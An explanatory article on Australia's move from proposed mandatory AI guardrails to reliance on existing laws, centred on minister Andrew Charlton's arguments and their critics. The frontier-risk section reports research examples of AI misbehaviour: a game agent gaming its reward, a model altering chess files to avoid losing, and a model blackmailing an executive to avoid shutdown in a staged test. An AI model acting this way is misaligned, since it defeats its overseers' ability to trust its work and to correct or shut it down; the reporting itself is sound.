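# Andrew Charlton on mandatory AI guardrails and existing Australian law

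## The 2024 guardrails proposal and how it was dropped

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten legally binding duties, which it called mandatory guardrails, for organisations that develop or deploy artificial intelligence in high-risk settings. These are settings where AI could seriously affect people's rights, health, safety or livelihoods. Fifteen months later the government dropped the proposal and chose to rely on existing laws, including consumer, privacy and anti-discrimination law, and on the regulators who enforce them. Andrew Charlton has been one of the main public defenders of that choice.

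Charlton is an economist with an Oxford doctorate who advised Prime Minister Kevin Rudd during the global financial crisis and later founded the consultancy AlphaBeta. He entered parliament in 2022 as the Labor member for Parramatta in western Sydney. After the May 2025 election, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made him Assistant Minister for Science, Technology and the Digital Economy, and Cabinet Secretary. The senior minister in the portfolio is Senator Tim Ayres, who is Minister for Industry and Innovation and Minister for Science. Charlton and Ayres signed the foreword to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025), the policy that replaced the guardrails. Ed Husic, the industry and science minister until May 2025, had drawn up the guardrails.

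### What the government proposed

Husic's department, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, had been consulting on AI since 2023. In an interim response in January 2024, the government found that existing law did not sufficiently prevent some harms before they occurred, and that voluntary commitments from companies would not make up for this. The department's September proposals paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), described the regulatory system as "not fit for purpose to respond to the distinct risks that AI poses".

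The department gave fairly concrete reasons for the proposal. Legislators wrote many statutes on the assumption that a human makes the decision, so it is unclear who is responsible when software makes it. Most duties fall on the business that uses a model, and few on the company that built it. Someone whom an AI system has treated unfairly may have a valid legal claim but no way to prove it, because nobody outside the developer can see how the system reached its result. Much of the law also applies only after the harm is done. The department wanted duties that apply before a product reaches the market, as they already do for medicines and medical devices.

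Under the proposed principles, an organisation would have decided whether a use was high-risk by weighing the possible harm to a person's human rights, physical or mental health, safety and legal position, the possible harm to groups and to the economy, society, environment and rule of law, and how severe and widespread the harm might be. The European Union and Canada had drawn up lists of high-risk uses instead. The department leaned towards principles because a list can include harmless applications, but it asked for views on both. In the department's examples, software that scans CVs and judges whether applicants suit a job would count as high-risk, but software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records would not.

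General-purpose models did not fit this scheme because nobody can list all their uses in advance. The department therefore proposed to apply the guardrails to every such model, whatever its use. It was not quite consistent about this, since elsewhere in the paper it referred only to "advanced, highly-capable" models and asked whether to set a threshold by the amount of computation used in training, such as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. Developers of the largest models would also have had to tell the government about training runs that might produce dangerous capabilities.

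The table groups the ten guardrails by purpose and applies them, as an illustration, to a CV scanner that a software firm sells to a large employer.

| Purpose | Guardrails | What they would mean for the CV scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Find and reduce risks early | Risk management (2), data governance (3), testing and monitoring (4) | The firm documents where its training CVs came from and what biases they contain. It compares the scanner's results across sexes, ages and ethnic groups before sale, and both firm and employer keep checking afterwards. |
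| Protect the people affected | Human oversight (5), notice (6), a way to challenge outcomes (7) | The employer tells applicants that AI helps to decide. A recruiter who understands the scanner's limits can reverse a rejection, and a rejected applicant can complain. |
| Share information along the supply chain | Transparency between organisations (8) | The firm tells the employer about the scanner's data, limits and known risks. The employer reports failures back. |
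| Show compliance | Published accountability process (1), records (9), conformity assessment (10) | Both name who is responsible and keep files that a regulator can demand. The firm, an outside assessor or a regulator certifies the scanner before sale, and again after major changes. |

Husic also used hiring as his example when he launched the paper (*Press conference on AI guardrails policy*). An employer who rejects applicants for their sex or race already breaks the law, whether or not software is involved. The guardrails would have kept that prohibition and added requirements for testing, notice and record-keeping, which make a breach easier to prevent or prove. Since then, the two sides have argued mostly about whether those additions justify a new layer of regulation.

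Husic released a voluntary version of the standard on the same day so that businesses could start at once. He cited a survey in which around 80 per cent of businesses believed they were doing the right thing on AI, while fewer than a third followed best practice. When asked about fines and a starting date for the mandatory version, he deferred both questions to a four-week consultation.

### Three ways to make the guardrails law

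The Department of Industry, Science and Resources proposed three legal routes to mandatory guardrails. Under the first, each agency would write the guardrails into the laws it already administers. Businesses and regulators know those laws, and a firm in a single sector would face little duplication. But agencies might adopt different definitions or delay, and duties that apply before sale could be added only to regimes that already allow for them. The department expected this route to make existing gaps and inconsistencies worse.

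The second option was framework legislation, a single statute with common definitions and guardrails that would take effect only as parliament amended other laws to refer to it. This would make the definitions consistent, but enforcement would still depend on existing regulators, many of which have no power over the companies that develop models.

The third option was an AI Act, a single statute for the whole economy with its own enforcement regime. An independent regulator would oversee it, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers. Only this option would reach developers everywhere. It risked duplicating existing law, so the department proposed that sector laws that already met the standard should apply instead. It gave medical devices as an example, following a bill then before the Canadian parliament. The department did not state a preference, but it said good drafting could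 mitigate nearly every drawback of the third option and was less generous about the first option's drawbacks.

All three routes would have led to binding guardrails. The first differs from the similar-sounding policy the government eventually adopted because it would have amended existing laws to add ten new duties, whereas the later policy relies on existing laws without those duties.

In November 2024, a Senate select committee on the adoption of AI backed the third route, recommending dedicated, economy-wide legislation for high-risk uses, with a list of those uses that expressly included general-purpose models such as large language models. No bill followed before the election. In August 2025, the Information Age article *AI laws should be a last resort* still described the government as preparing to regulate AI, potentially through an AI Act and bans on the riskiest uses.

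### The Productivity Commission's case

An intervention by the Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic policy, prompted that article. Its research paper *Making the most of the AI opportunity* (2024), published in the same month as the interim response, had already set out steps for regulators: check whether existing law covers a risk, amend that law if it does not, and write new rules only if their benefits exceed their costs. Within a fortnight of Husic's launch, Commissioner Stephen King repeated the argument in *The best way to regulate AI might be not to specifically regulate* (2024). He accepted that some new regulation would be needed, but as the place "where we end up, not where we begin".

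In December 2024 Treasurer Jim Chalmers asked the Productivity Commission for reforms that would lift Australia's weak productivity growth. Data and digital technology was one of five subjects, and the Commission released its interim report on it, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), on 5 August 2025. In its draft recommendations, which the legal blog barnoldlaw (2025) reproduced, the Commission asked the government to pause all steps towards mandatory guardrails until it had finished reviewing the gaps that AI creates in existing law. Even then, the Commission said, the guardrails should apply only to harms that neither existing frameworks nor new technology-neutral law could deal with. Technology-neutral law applies to a kind of conduct or harm whatever tool a person uses.

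The argument is that few of AI's risks are wholly new. Fraud, discrimination and fake sexual images all existed before AI, which makes them easier to carry out or produce and more common. On this view, regulators should address the risk AI adds beyond what would exist without it. A self-driving car, for example, should be compared with a licensed human driver rather than with a world free of accidents.

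The Commission therefore favoured technology-neutral changes to the law. It reasoned that parliament should forbid discrimination by any means, because a ban on employers discriminating with AI would leave a loophole for other methods and become outdated as the technology changed. Its model was a 2024 amendment to the Criminal Code that made it an offence to distribute sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. The Commission conceded that this approach sometimes fails. For example, Australia regulates the design of imported vehicles directly because rules about the harm alone would not keep defective cars off the road. A regulator may therefore adopt AI-specific rules, but only for particular uses and after trying the alternatives.

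In the final version of *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), the Productivity Commission raised three objections to the guardrails themselves. First, the proposal covered all high-risk uses without considering what existing or technology-neutral law could do. Second, it treated general-purpose models above some unspecified threshold as inherently high-risk, which might capture everyday tools such as ChatGPT and Claude. Third, the guardrails governed processes such as testing and record-keeping, so they would not directly prevent harm and would duplicate what some sectors already require. The Commission thought the content of the guardrails was reasonable as voluntary guidance, and noted that larger organisations already did much the same.

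The first objection overstates the case, because the department had discussed existing law at length and had proposed to exempt sectors that already met the standard. But it had not worked out which sectors those were, and the Commission was right about that. The Human Technology Institute, a research centre in Sydney, suggested a quick review of existing law alongside work on the guardrails. The Commission replied that nobody could design the guardrails sensibly without knowing the gaps in existing law. Some scholars thought the guardrails would help to settle who is liable when AI causes harm. The Commission answered that liability is already clear in some high-risk uses, and that the guardrails would not be enough to establish it in others.

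The third objection is harder to settle. Rules about process do not stop harm directly, but the department never supposed that they could prevent harm on their own. It wanted testing to catch faults early, and records and notice so that people could use the rights they already had. The Commission accepted that some laws may need such help but denied that all do, so the answer again depends on the reviews.

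### The $116 billion estimate

The Productivity Commission also estimated that Australia could expect AI to add more than $116 billion in economic activity over ten years. It began with published studies of AI's effect on multifactor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital together. The gains in these studies ranged from 0.5 to 13 per cent over ten years. After examining the studies' assumptions, the Commission judged that gains above 2.3 per cent were likely. A gain of 2.3 per cent would translate into labour productivity growth of about 4.3 per cent, worth $116 billion in 2023–24 prices if population, employment and working hours stayed at current levels.

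The Commission called this a "back of the envelope" estimate and stressed the uncertainty. The low end of its range is a gain of about $26 billion, and scaling proportionally would put the high end near $650 billion. Australia's annual output is roughly $2.7 trillion, so $116 billion is about 4.3 per cent of it. The figure therefore seems to be how much larger annual output might be by the end of the decade, not a total over ten years.

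The $116 billion figure is an estimate of what AI might add, not of what the guardrails would have cost. Using it to argue against the guardrails requires knowing how much adoption they would have prevented. Husic had used almost the same number to argue for them. He quoted industry modelling of up to $115 billion from generative AI by 2030, and said Australia would get it only if people trusted the technology enough to use it.

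On this point the Commission relied mainly on an analogy with the GDPR, the European Union's privacy regulation. Studies found that after the GDPR took effect, European firms cut data storage by 26 per cent relative to American ones, venture investment in technology fell by 24 per cent, and the number of new apps entering the market halved. The Commission acknowledged that most of this evidence is short-term and that firms may have adapted since. The GDPR is also much broader than the guardrails, since it covers nearly every business that handles personal data. Several Australian firms also complained to the Commission that uncertainty about the rules was holding them back. The accounting software company MYOB asked for clarity about the timing and scope of the guardrails, which a government can provide either by legislating or by deciding not to.

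The Commission also could not point to a settled international practice. It found that jurisdictions with no AI-specific legislation in force produced 49 per cent of the OECD's output, counting American states separately. Those with broad laws produced 35 per cent, and those with narrow laws produced the rest. The Canadian bill that the department had used as its model lapsed before Canada's 2025 election.

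### What the National AI Plan decided

The government released the National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. In the plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that the government's approach "will continue to build on Australia's robust existing legal and regulatory frameworks". Agencies and regulators would keep responsibility for AI harms in their own fields. A new AI Safety Institute would test models, watch for emerging risks and advise ministers and regulators, but would have no enforcement powers. The chapter doesn't mention the mandatory guardrails, so it only implies that they were dropped. MLex reported the joint statement by Charlton and Ayres under the headline *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms* (2025). In *Australia's national AI plan has just been released*, the legal scholars Goldenfein, Parker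 and Weatherall (2025) called the decision "a major reversal". The voluntary guardrails were kept in shortened form, as six "essential practices" in official guidance for business.

The department that had found the regulatory system unfit for purpose in 2024 now described the country's laws as strong and largely technology-neutral. In the meantime, a Treasury review had found that consumers have the same protections for AI products as for other goods, with minor points to clarify, and the medicines regulator had reviewed its own legislation and judged it largely appropriate. But these are two of the better-regulated parts of the economy, and the Productivity Commission was still urging agencies to begin reviews in fields where none had started. The timing suggests that the Commission's interim report influenced the government, though Husic's departure in May may have mattered as much.

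The Productivity Commission's final report is dated 10 December, and the law firm Mallesons says in *Productivity Commission releases final report into Harnessing Data and Digital Technologies* that it was made public on 19 December. By then the government had already dropped the guardrails, so there was no proposal left to pause. The Commission welcomed the plan, referred to the guardrails as the government's "previous proposal", and kept its recommendation that AI-specific regulation "should be a last resort". It added that an explicit commitment to that principle would give firms more certainty.

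The government had not made that commitment. It called the plan a "starting point" and wrote that it "will not hesitate to intervene" if bad actors or broader harms required more regulation. That is a looser standard than the Commission's, which requires proof that existing and technology-neutral law have both failed. The government was still considering privacy reform, restrictions on "nudify" apps and measures against algorithmic bias. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources also promised "decisive action" where necessary as frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) emerged, but did not say what would make it necessary. In November 2026 the government changed course on frontier AI, announcing mandatory safety standards and a regulator for the companies that build it.

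## Charlton's case for using existing laws and regulators

Charlton argued for light regulation before the government formally dropped the guardrails. In mid-September 2025, eleven weeks before the National AI Plan, he told technology companies in Sydney that Australia would regulate AI "as much as necessary and as little as possible". Panichi (2025), in *Our AI regulation will be light-touch, Australian minister tells tech companies*, also reported him saying that people needed protection from the "risks and hazards" of such a large change. The phrase "as much as necessary" does not define what is necessary. Charlton gave his reasons over the next ten months, and their emphasis shifted. By June 2026 he was defending rules that some in the industry had called too tough.

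In *2025 AI Leadership Summit*, a speech given in Brisbane in October, Charlton (2025) discussed regulation only briefly. He said that Australia already had strong consumer, privacy, online safety and competition laws, and that the government was acting against particular harms from AI. He spent more of the speech on the economic opportunity, and quoted the Productivity Commission's $116 billion estimate as the gain from getting policy right.

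Charlton gave a fuller defence after the plan came out, at a Human Technology Institute (HTI) symposium in Sydney. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Media centre* dates the speech to 12 February 2026. In his *Keynote speech to the HTI Symposium on Regulatory Certainty for AI Adoption*, he said people often asked him and Ayres why the government had not introduced an omnibus AI law or a central AI authority "up to this point". He therefore presented the decision as provisional, which is a weaker position than holding that an AI Act would be wrong in principle.

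### Duplication and abdication

Charlton objected mainly to the central authority. He argued that AI will affect every part of government and the economy, so a separate AI agency would have to work in every existing regulator's field. It might duplicate their work, so that an employer whose software screened out women would answer to two bodies for the same conduct. Or the existing regulators might conclude that AI was no longer their responsibility and stop looking for it, which Charlton called abdication.

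In *Australian's attitudes to AI, trust and regulation*, given in Parramatta on 5 May 2026, Charlton said that AI was "a horizontal" that runs through every field, not "a vertical", a self-contained field that one agency could supervise. He therefore wanted every regulator to treat AI as a core responsibility.

The metaphor supports his case less than he suggested. Personal data is also used in every sector, yet Australia has a single national privacy regulator. Consumer law and anti-discrimination law, on which Charlton relies, apply across the economy too. They differ from an AI Act because each deals with a kind of harm rather than a kind of tool. The Productivity Commission makes this argument for technology-neutral law, and it supports Charlton's position better than the breadth of AI does.

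The risk that existing regulators would leave AI to a central authority is more serious than the risk of duplication, which the exemptions in the 2024 proposal could have limited. Careful drafting can do little about an agency that has lost interest. But regulators can also neglect AI when there is no central authority. If every agency is responsible, two agencies may both ignore a harm that falls between them. Charlton accepted that regulators needed clear boundaries, and gave the AI Safety Institute the job of setting them.

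Both objections also apply to only part of the government's 2024 proposal. One of its three legal options would have written the guardrails into existing statutes and left existing regulators to enforce them. Charlton's case against a central authority does not apply to that option. To reject it, he needs a reason to think the ten duties themselves are unnecessary or badly designed, and the Productivity Commission said much more about that question than he did.

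### Agility and predictability

At the HTI symposium Charlton added that a single AI Act "could be out of date the moment it gets passed". That depends on what the Act contains. A list of high-risk uses or a threshold based on computing power would go out of date quickly. A duty to test a product before sale and keep the results would last longer because it doesn't describe the technology, and most of the ten guardrails were duties of that sort. Existing statutes can also be slow to change. In June 2026 Charlton said the attorney-general was still working on a second round of privacy reform.

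Charlton favoured new laws for specific risks over a general Act. He said in Parramatta that the government's approach was "to act when we see real risks". His usual example was "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude image. He had said in Brisbane that the communications minister would restrict them, and by May he was citing a ban as an example of government action. He also cited the criminal offence of sharing deepfakes without consent.

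The offence applies to whoever shares the image, whatever tool produced it, while a ban on nudify apps applies to the tool and can stop a supplier before anyone has used the app on a victim. Charlton's approach therefore allows AI-specific law, including law that takes effect before the harm, once the government has identified a particular product. It offers less protection against a product the government hasn't noticed yet, which the guardrails would have covered from the start if its use counted as high-risk.

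Charlton also argued that "moving too slowly is not the biggest risk". He told the symposium that the deeper risk was governments moving unpredictably, swinging from a light touch to over-correction, a point he credited to HTI and others. HTI had set out the economics in September 2025 with e61, a research institute that Charlton co-founded before he entered parliament. Walker (2026) notes in *Australia's Plan to Turn Compute Into Sovereign AI* that he is no longer involved with e61.

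A firm that adopts AI seriously has to pay for software, retraining and new ways of working. It cannot recover much of that money if it changes its mind, and the returns may take years. Brennan, Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Productivity, and Australia's Choice of Regulatory Framework*, reasoned that a firm that does not know what the law will require by then has a good reason to wait. They cited research linking policy uncertainty to lower investment and employment, and some evidence that a rise in uncertainty does more harm than an equal fall does good. This research covers economic and policy uncertainty in general, so applying it to AI rules is a plausible inference.

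Brennan and colleagues compared a permissive model, a prescriptive one like the European Union's, and a technology-neutral one. They preferred the technology-neutral model, provided that regulators interpret the law consistently, have enough resources and act early, and that the government is willing to write AI-specific rules where there is a strong case for them. They wanted certainty to come from stable principles, since no government can credibly promise to keep detailed rules for a fast-changing technology the same.

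Charlton's version is harder to reconcile with the rest of his argument. A government that legislates whenever a risk appears, and has declined to pass an AI Act only "up to this point", can't tell firms what rules they will face in three years. A stated test for new legislation would help, but the government had not adopted the one the Productivity Commission offered. The government's reversal on the guardrails was an example of the unpredictability that worried him.

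### What the AI Safety Institute does

The AI Safety Institute is the new part of the system. Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption* reports that it started on 2 June 2026. It is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and Information Age's *AI expert Toby Walsh slams govt for not regulating harms* puts its cost at $30 million. By July its staff included people who had worked at Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it had agreed to share methods and expertise with its British and Canadian counterparts.

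In Parramatta, Charlton said the institute identifies a coming risk, assigns it to an existing agency, and lends that agency technical skills if it needs them. The agency then acts under its own law. In July he named medical devices as one field where this matters, but did not work through an example. Suppose a company sells software that reads chest X-rays and flags possible tumours.

1. The institute tests the kind of model behind the software and finds that its accuracy drops sharply on images from older scanners.
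2. It refers the problem to the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices, including diagnostic software.
3. The regulator knows how to judge clinical evidence but may have few people who can probe an AI model, so the institute helps to design the tests.
4. The regulator asks the company for results and can restrict or withdraw the product if it is unsafe.
5. The institute then learns that patients are also showing their X-rays to a general-purpose chatbot. Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on the purpose for which its maker supplies it, so the regulator may have no hold over the chatbot. Ministers would have to decide whether to change the law.

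Medical devices are a favourable case for Charlton because they already have a specialist regulator with powers that apply before sale. The same process would work less well for a CV scanner. No agency approves recruitment software before employers use it, and the Australian Human Rights Commission deals with discrimination largely through complaints from people who believe they have suffered it. Rejected applicants may never learn that they had grounds to complain. The institute can give an agency like the Commission expertise, but not the power to inspect software in advance.

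Charlton was vague about how risks would be allocated among agencies, the step that should prevent abdication. In February he said that the institute would "engage with departments and regulators", and in July that it worked with regulators "without being a regulator itself". He spoke of allocating risks only in May. An institute with no authority over other agencies can recommend that one of them take on a problem, but a busy agency can decline, or two agencies can each say the other is responsible. Charlton did not explain in any of these speeches who would then decide.

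### The trust argument

From May 2026 Charlton talked more about trust. He argued that Australians distrust AI and that people are slow to use what they distrust, so rules that make AI safer should also increase its use.

Charlton gave the Parramatta speech in response to a report by the Tech Policy Design Institute, a Canberra think tank (MLex, *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says*, 2026). The institute had surveyed a nationally representative sample of more than 2,300 Australians and run focus groups. Lagonsin (2026), in *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide*, reported that 85 per cent supported government oversight and 70 per cent said they would use AI more if strong rules were in place. People with a general understanding of AI were 39 per cent more likely to support regulation than those who knew little about it, which counts against the view that demand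 for rules comes from ignorance.

The largest group in the Tech Policy Design Institute's *Earning trust*, at 45 per cent, is open to AI but wants clear safeguards first. Another 28 per cent are enthusiasts who think regulation helps the economy, 15 per cent are entrenched sceptics, and 12 per cent prefer to find their own way.

On 2 June, Charlton told the AFR AI Summit, a business conference in Canberra, that a shortage of trust was the greatest threat to Australia's success in AI (*Speech to AFR AI Summit*). His figures came from a larger survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, which helped to fund it. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. They randomly assigned each respondent one of four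 subjects (generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general) and asked about attitudes to that subject.

Only 30 per cent of Australians thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, the lowest share of any country surveyed. 36 per cent were willing to trust AI, and 78 per cent were concerned about harmful outcomes. Charlton also noted that only 24 per cent had any training in AI, compared with 39 per cent worldwide. He thought this scepticism was reasonable, because people suspected that they would bear the risks while large foreign companies took the rewards.

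The surveys show that Australians are wary of AI, but they are weaker evidence that wariness keeps people from using it. The 70 per cent figure is based on respondents' predictions about themselves. Gillespie and colleagues found that half of Australians already used AI regularly, and Charlton had told his Brisbane audience that Australia ranked third in the world for use per head. Trust may matter more for uses that people do not choose, such as an employer's hiring software, or for what they will tolerate nearby.

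Charlton's strongest evidence concerned data centres. He said legislators in at least eleven American states had introduced bills in 2026 to pause or ban data centre construction, and local opposition had blocked an estimated $18 billion of projects. The Australian government had therefore told developers early on to bring new renewable power and pay their full share of grid costs. When companies complained that this would scare off investors, he answered that such rules made investment durable.

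Charlton differs from the Productivity Commission on this point, although both prefer existing regulators. The Commission treated regulation as a cost and wanted proof that the benefits were larger. Charlton told the summit in June that "trust is not the price we pay for growth. Trust produces it." The Commission's reasoning favours waiting when the evidence for a new rule is uncertain, while Charlton's may favour going ahead because the rule would reassure people.

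This is close to Husic's argument for the mandatory guardrails. To use it for the opposite policy, Charlton must also assume that existing laws and regulators can earn as much trust as new AI legislation would. The surveys give some support for that assumption. Gillespie and colleagues found that 80 per cent of Australians expected oversight by government and existing regulators. But only 30 per cent thought current laws and safeguards adequate, a finding Charlton left out of his June speech. The fieldwork predates the National AI Plan, so it doesn't measure opinion of the plan.

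Lack of awareness may explain some of the doubt, since 90 per cent of Australians did not know of any law or policy that applied to AI in their country. This helps Charlton's case, because people who have never heard of a law are poor judges of whether it is adequate. But a law they have never heard of will not reassure them, and protections spread across many statutes are harder to notice than one Act with AI in its title. The Tech Policy Design Institute found that 49 per cent preferred sector-specific regulation, but that figure includes people who also wanted an AI Act, so it does not show how many would be content with Charlton's approach.

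### Frontier risk and "faster rules"

On 7 July 2026 Charlton addressed the AI Safety Forum in Sydney. MLex's headline, *AI safety not the brake on opportunity but the enabler* (2026), came from his argument about trust, but most of the speech was about frontier AI. In *AI Safety Forum*, Charlton divided AI safety into two horizons. The near horizon covers familiar harms, such as unsafe apps for children, intrusive surveillance of workers and welfare decisions that nobody can explain. The far horizon covers systems that act with little supervision, the spread of knowledge useful for biological weapons, mass persuasion by chatbots and, "above all", misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

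Charlton gave three examples of misalignment. In 2016 OpenAI researchers rewarded a program with points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle a lagoon hitting targets without finishing the race. In 2025 researchers asked advanced models to beat a strong chess program, and one that was losing altered the files recording the pieces' positions. In a stress test the same year, a model managing a fictional company's email discovered that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of trials. Charlton stressed that researchers had engineered the email scenario and that nobody had seen such behaviour in the real world. He used the examples to argue for testing models early, and they support that argument better than any estimate of how often deployed systems misbehave.

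Charlton then said that "we do not let aircraft fly without airworthiness certification", and that Australia should not let unaligned AI into critical infrastructure either. Airworthiness certification is compulsory before use, and an authority can refuse it. The AI Safety Institute has no such power. The nearest equivalent to certification in Australian policy was the tenth guardrail, conformity assessment before release.

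The comparison can be read in a way that better supports Charlton's case. Aviation has its own regulator, and he was speaking of AI entering infrastructure, not of every model a company builds. The agencies that oversee power grids or hospitals could each bar operators from using a system that had not passed a test. But they would need a reliable test of alignment, and none exists yet. CSIRO, the national science agency, was leading a project with the institute on how people might oversee and verify capable systems, with results due later in 2026.

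In the same speech, Charlton defended a system in which regulators of consumer products, medicines, workplaces and online services would apply existing laws, and the government would add powers and enforce the law more strictly where those laws fell short. He described the result as "faster rules" and denied that it meant fewer of them. This is often right in the near term, since a law against misleading consumers already covers a misleading chatbot. But where a regulator lacks the power it needs, parliament still has to grant it, perhaps separately for each agency. Still, the promise of new powers was firmer than anything in the September formula, and the independent MP Kate Chaney took it as a sign of a tougher policy in *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026).

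The existing system is less suited to frontier risks. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous before any hospital, bank or employer has bought it, so there may be no sector regulator to whom the institute can refer the problem. Regulators also usually need a responsible firm on which to impose a duty, but Charlton said that when thousands of AI agents deal with one another, harm can arise even though no single organisation has done anything wrong or can see the whole system.

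His two speeches also conflict about when to act. In May he said the government would legislate when it saw real risks. In July he said that frontier AI requires a response to "risks we cannot yet fully evidence", because conclusive proof may come too late. That is a good reason to test models early, which the institute was already doing. A week later Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, asked whether the institute would be enough. Testing can reveal that a model is dangerous, but in July 2026 no Australian agency had the job of making its developer fix or withhold it.

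## The case for AI-specific law, and Charlton's replies

Most critics of the National AI Plan agreed with Charlton that existing regulators should deal with AI in their own fields, but thought this left too much uncovered. They disagreed on a remedy, and some doubted that a single AI Act or the 2024 guardrails were the right one.

### Who wanted what

In June 2025, a few weeks after losing the ministry, Ed Husic told a business conference that Australia should have "at least our own AI Act", according to InnovationAus' *Treasury hard heads holding back tech sector*. A year later he told ABC News (2026) that the government had "blinked" because it feared provoking Donald Trump, whose allies were already attacking Australia's social media laws. Ayres denied this, pointing out that the government had restricted under-16s' access to social media. Husic was inferring his colleagues' motives, since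 he had left the ministry months before the plan appeared.

Crossbenchers disagreed about what form a law should take. The Greens senator David Shoebridge told a technology conference in 2025 that moving away from dedicated AI regulation was "reckless". Kate Chaney, the independent member for Curtin, said in July 2026 that the government had taken a "hands-off approach", but she did not insist on a single Act. She had published 18 recommendations, and her priorities included a digital duty of care, which would require technology companies to anticipate and prevent harm from their products. The government had already promised this duty, but she wanted it sooner.

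The independent senator David Pocock and the Greens added their own recommendations to the Senate inquiry into AI. The Australian Government (2026) replied to the inquiry in March 2026, sixteen months after the final report. It listed two of Pocock's recommendations under safety and regulation, and the Greens' under data centres, workers, copyright and automated decisions. It responded to these, and to the committee's call for an economy-wide law, by describing its existing policies without saying which recommendations it accepted. Middleton (2026) reported in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* that Tony Sheldon, the Labor senator who chaired the inquiry, had since changed his mind about a single Act.

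Good Ancestors, a charity concerned with humanity's long-term future, worried most about frontier models. It supported the direction of the 2024 proposal, but argued in *Mandatory Guardrails* that one set of duties for every model, developer and deployer would regulate some too much, others too little, or both. It wanted meaningful obligations on the companies that build the most capable systems. Digital Rights Watch, which campaigns on privacy and civil liberties online, was more concerned with harm already happening, and regretted the loss of the guardrails themselves.

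Business groups generally backed the use of existing laws. Industry respondents to the 2024 consultation warned that the guardrails could hold back productivity and innovation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The Australian Finance Industry Association told Treasury in November 2024 that consumer law already covered the risks and needed no AI-specific amendments (*Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law*). Some business groups qualified their support. Andrew McKellar of the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry told Middleton that business did not oppose standards suited to Australia, but feared that they might become a real constraint. Innes Willox of the Australian Industry Group wanted a single national approach, but not a single national AI law.

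### Do existing laws leave gaps?

InnovationAus' *All quiet on the mandatory guardrail front* reported that in August 2025 Treasurer Jim Chalmers promised to review the gaps in existing law before the government considered an AI Act. Two reviews the government had already commissioned give the most concrete evidence about those gaps.

The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) concluded that the law, which covers sales to consumers across the whole economy, could broadly cope with AI. Treasury officials thought the consumer regulator needed no new powers to deal with AI, and that Australians had protections similar to or better than those in the European Union, Britain and Singapore.

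Treasury also found three weak points in the consumer law. It is sometimes unclear whether an AI product is a good or a service, which matters because the law makes manufacturers liable for safety defects in goods. The definition of "manufacturer" does not make clear enough what duties each company in an AI supply chain has. And manufacturers' defences may not work as intended when a company keeps some control of its product after selling it, as software companies do through updates. Treasury suggested narrow amendments, and the government said it would make the changes "when appropriate" (Australian Treasury's *Review confirms consumer law protects Australians in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025)).

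None of these repairs needs an AI Act, so the review supports Charlton's position. But Treasury asked whether people who buy AI products are as well protected as people who buy anything else. That question doesn't cover a job applicant rejected by a CV scanner, because the applicant didn't buy the scanner. The review also left discrimination and privacy to other laws, and it did not cover the parallel consumer rules for financial services.

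In July 2025, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) published its own review, *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence*. According to Gordon, Wolbers and colleagues (2025), in *TGA publishes consultation findings*, the TGA found the rules broadly suitable for AI but recommended targeted reforms and an urgent look at digital mental health tools.

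The TGA's best example was the AI scribe, software that drafts a doctor's notes of a consultation. The TGA found that scribes often also suggest diagnoses and treatments, which makes them medical devices that need approval before sale (The Medical Republic's *Vendors want AI scribe clarity, welcome TGA review*). Developers had claimed that scribes were not medical devices. By July 2026 the TGA had issued guidance on AI software and made medical software one of its 12 enforcement priorities for 2026 and 2027 (Clayton Utz's *Healthcare software*).

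A specialist regulator applied an old definition to a new product, which is how Charlton says the system should work. The law already covered the product, but developers were not following it. A duty to get approval before sale does little until someone enforces it, and the same would have been true of the guardrails.

The gap is clearer in privacy law. Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner who co-directs the Human Technology Institute, told ABC News that the law was "dangerously out of date" and largely drafted before the internet. The National AI Plan had called Australia's privacy protections robust. In 2022 the Attorney-General's Department proposed giving people a right to ask how an automated decision about them was made, and in March 2026 the Australian Government was still considering it. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their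 privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they largely automate and what personal information they use to make them. A rejected job applicant could learn from the policy that an employer uses software to screen CVs, but not why theirs was rejected.

Goldenfein and colleagues, the legal scholars who called the plan a reversal, focused on these unfinished reforms. They argued that the government's confidence in existing law would be more credible if it had explained in the plan how it would clear the backlog of reforms to privacy, consumer protection, copyright, automated government decisions and online safety. This criticism applies even if Charlton is right to rely on existing laws, because the government would still have to keep them up to date. Charlton has promised to strengthen them where necessary, but that does not address the complaint that the reforms are delayed.

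Two other legal researchers, Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), doubted that anyone knew how far existing law reached. In *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, they noted that there had been almost no test cases on AI in negligence, discrimination, consumer or administrative law. They added that the government had still not dealt systematically with the difficulties it had itself identified in applying existing law. They also quoted Charlton's praise of regulatory certainty against him. A law can be broad enough to cover AI and still leave a business unsure what it requires, and Charlton's speeches do not say how firms should manage until the courts decide.

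The Human Technology Institute had offered a partial answer in its October 2024 submission on the guardrails, proposing that whoever is responsible for a decision made with AI be presumed legally liable for its effects unless they can prove otherwise. The institute suggested this as part of a guardrails law, but took no view on the government's overall mix of AI-specific and technology-neutral reform. Parliament could just as well add such a presumption to existing statutes.

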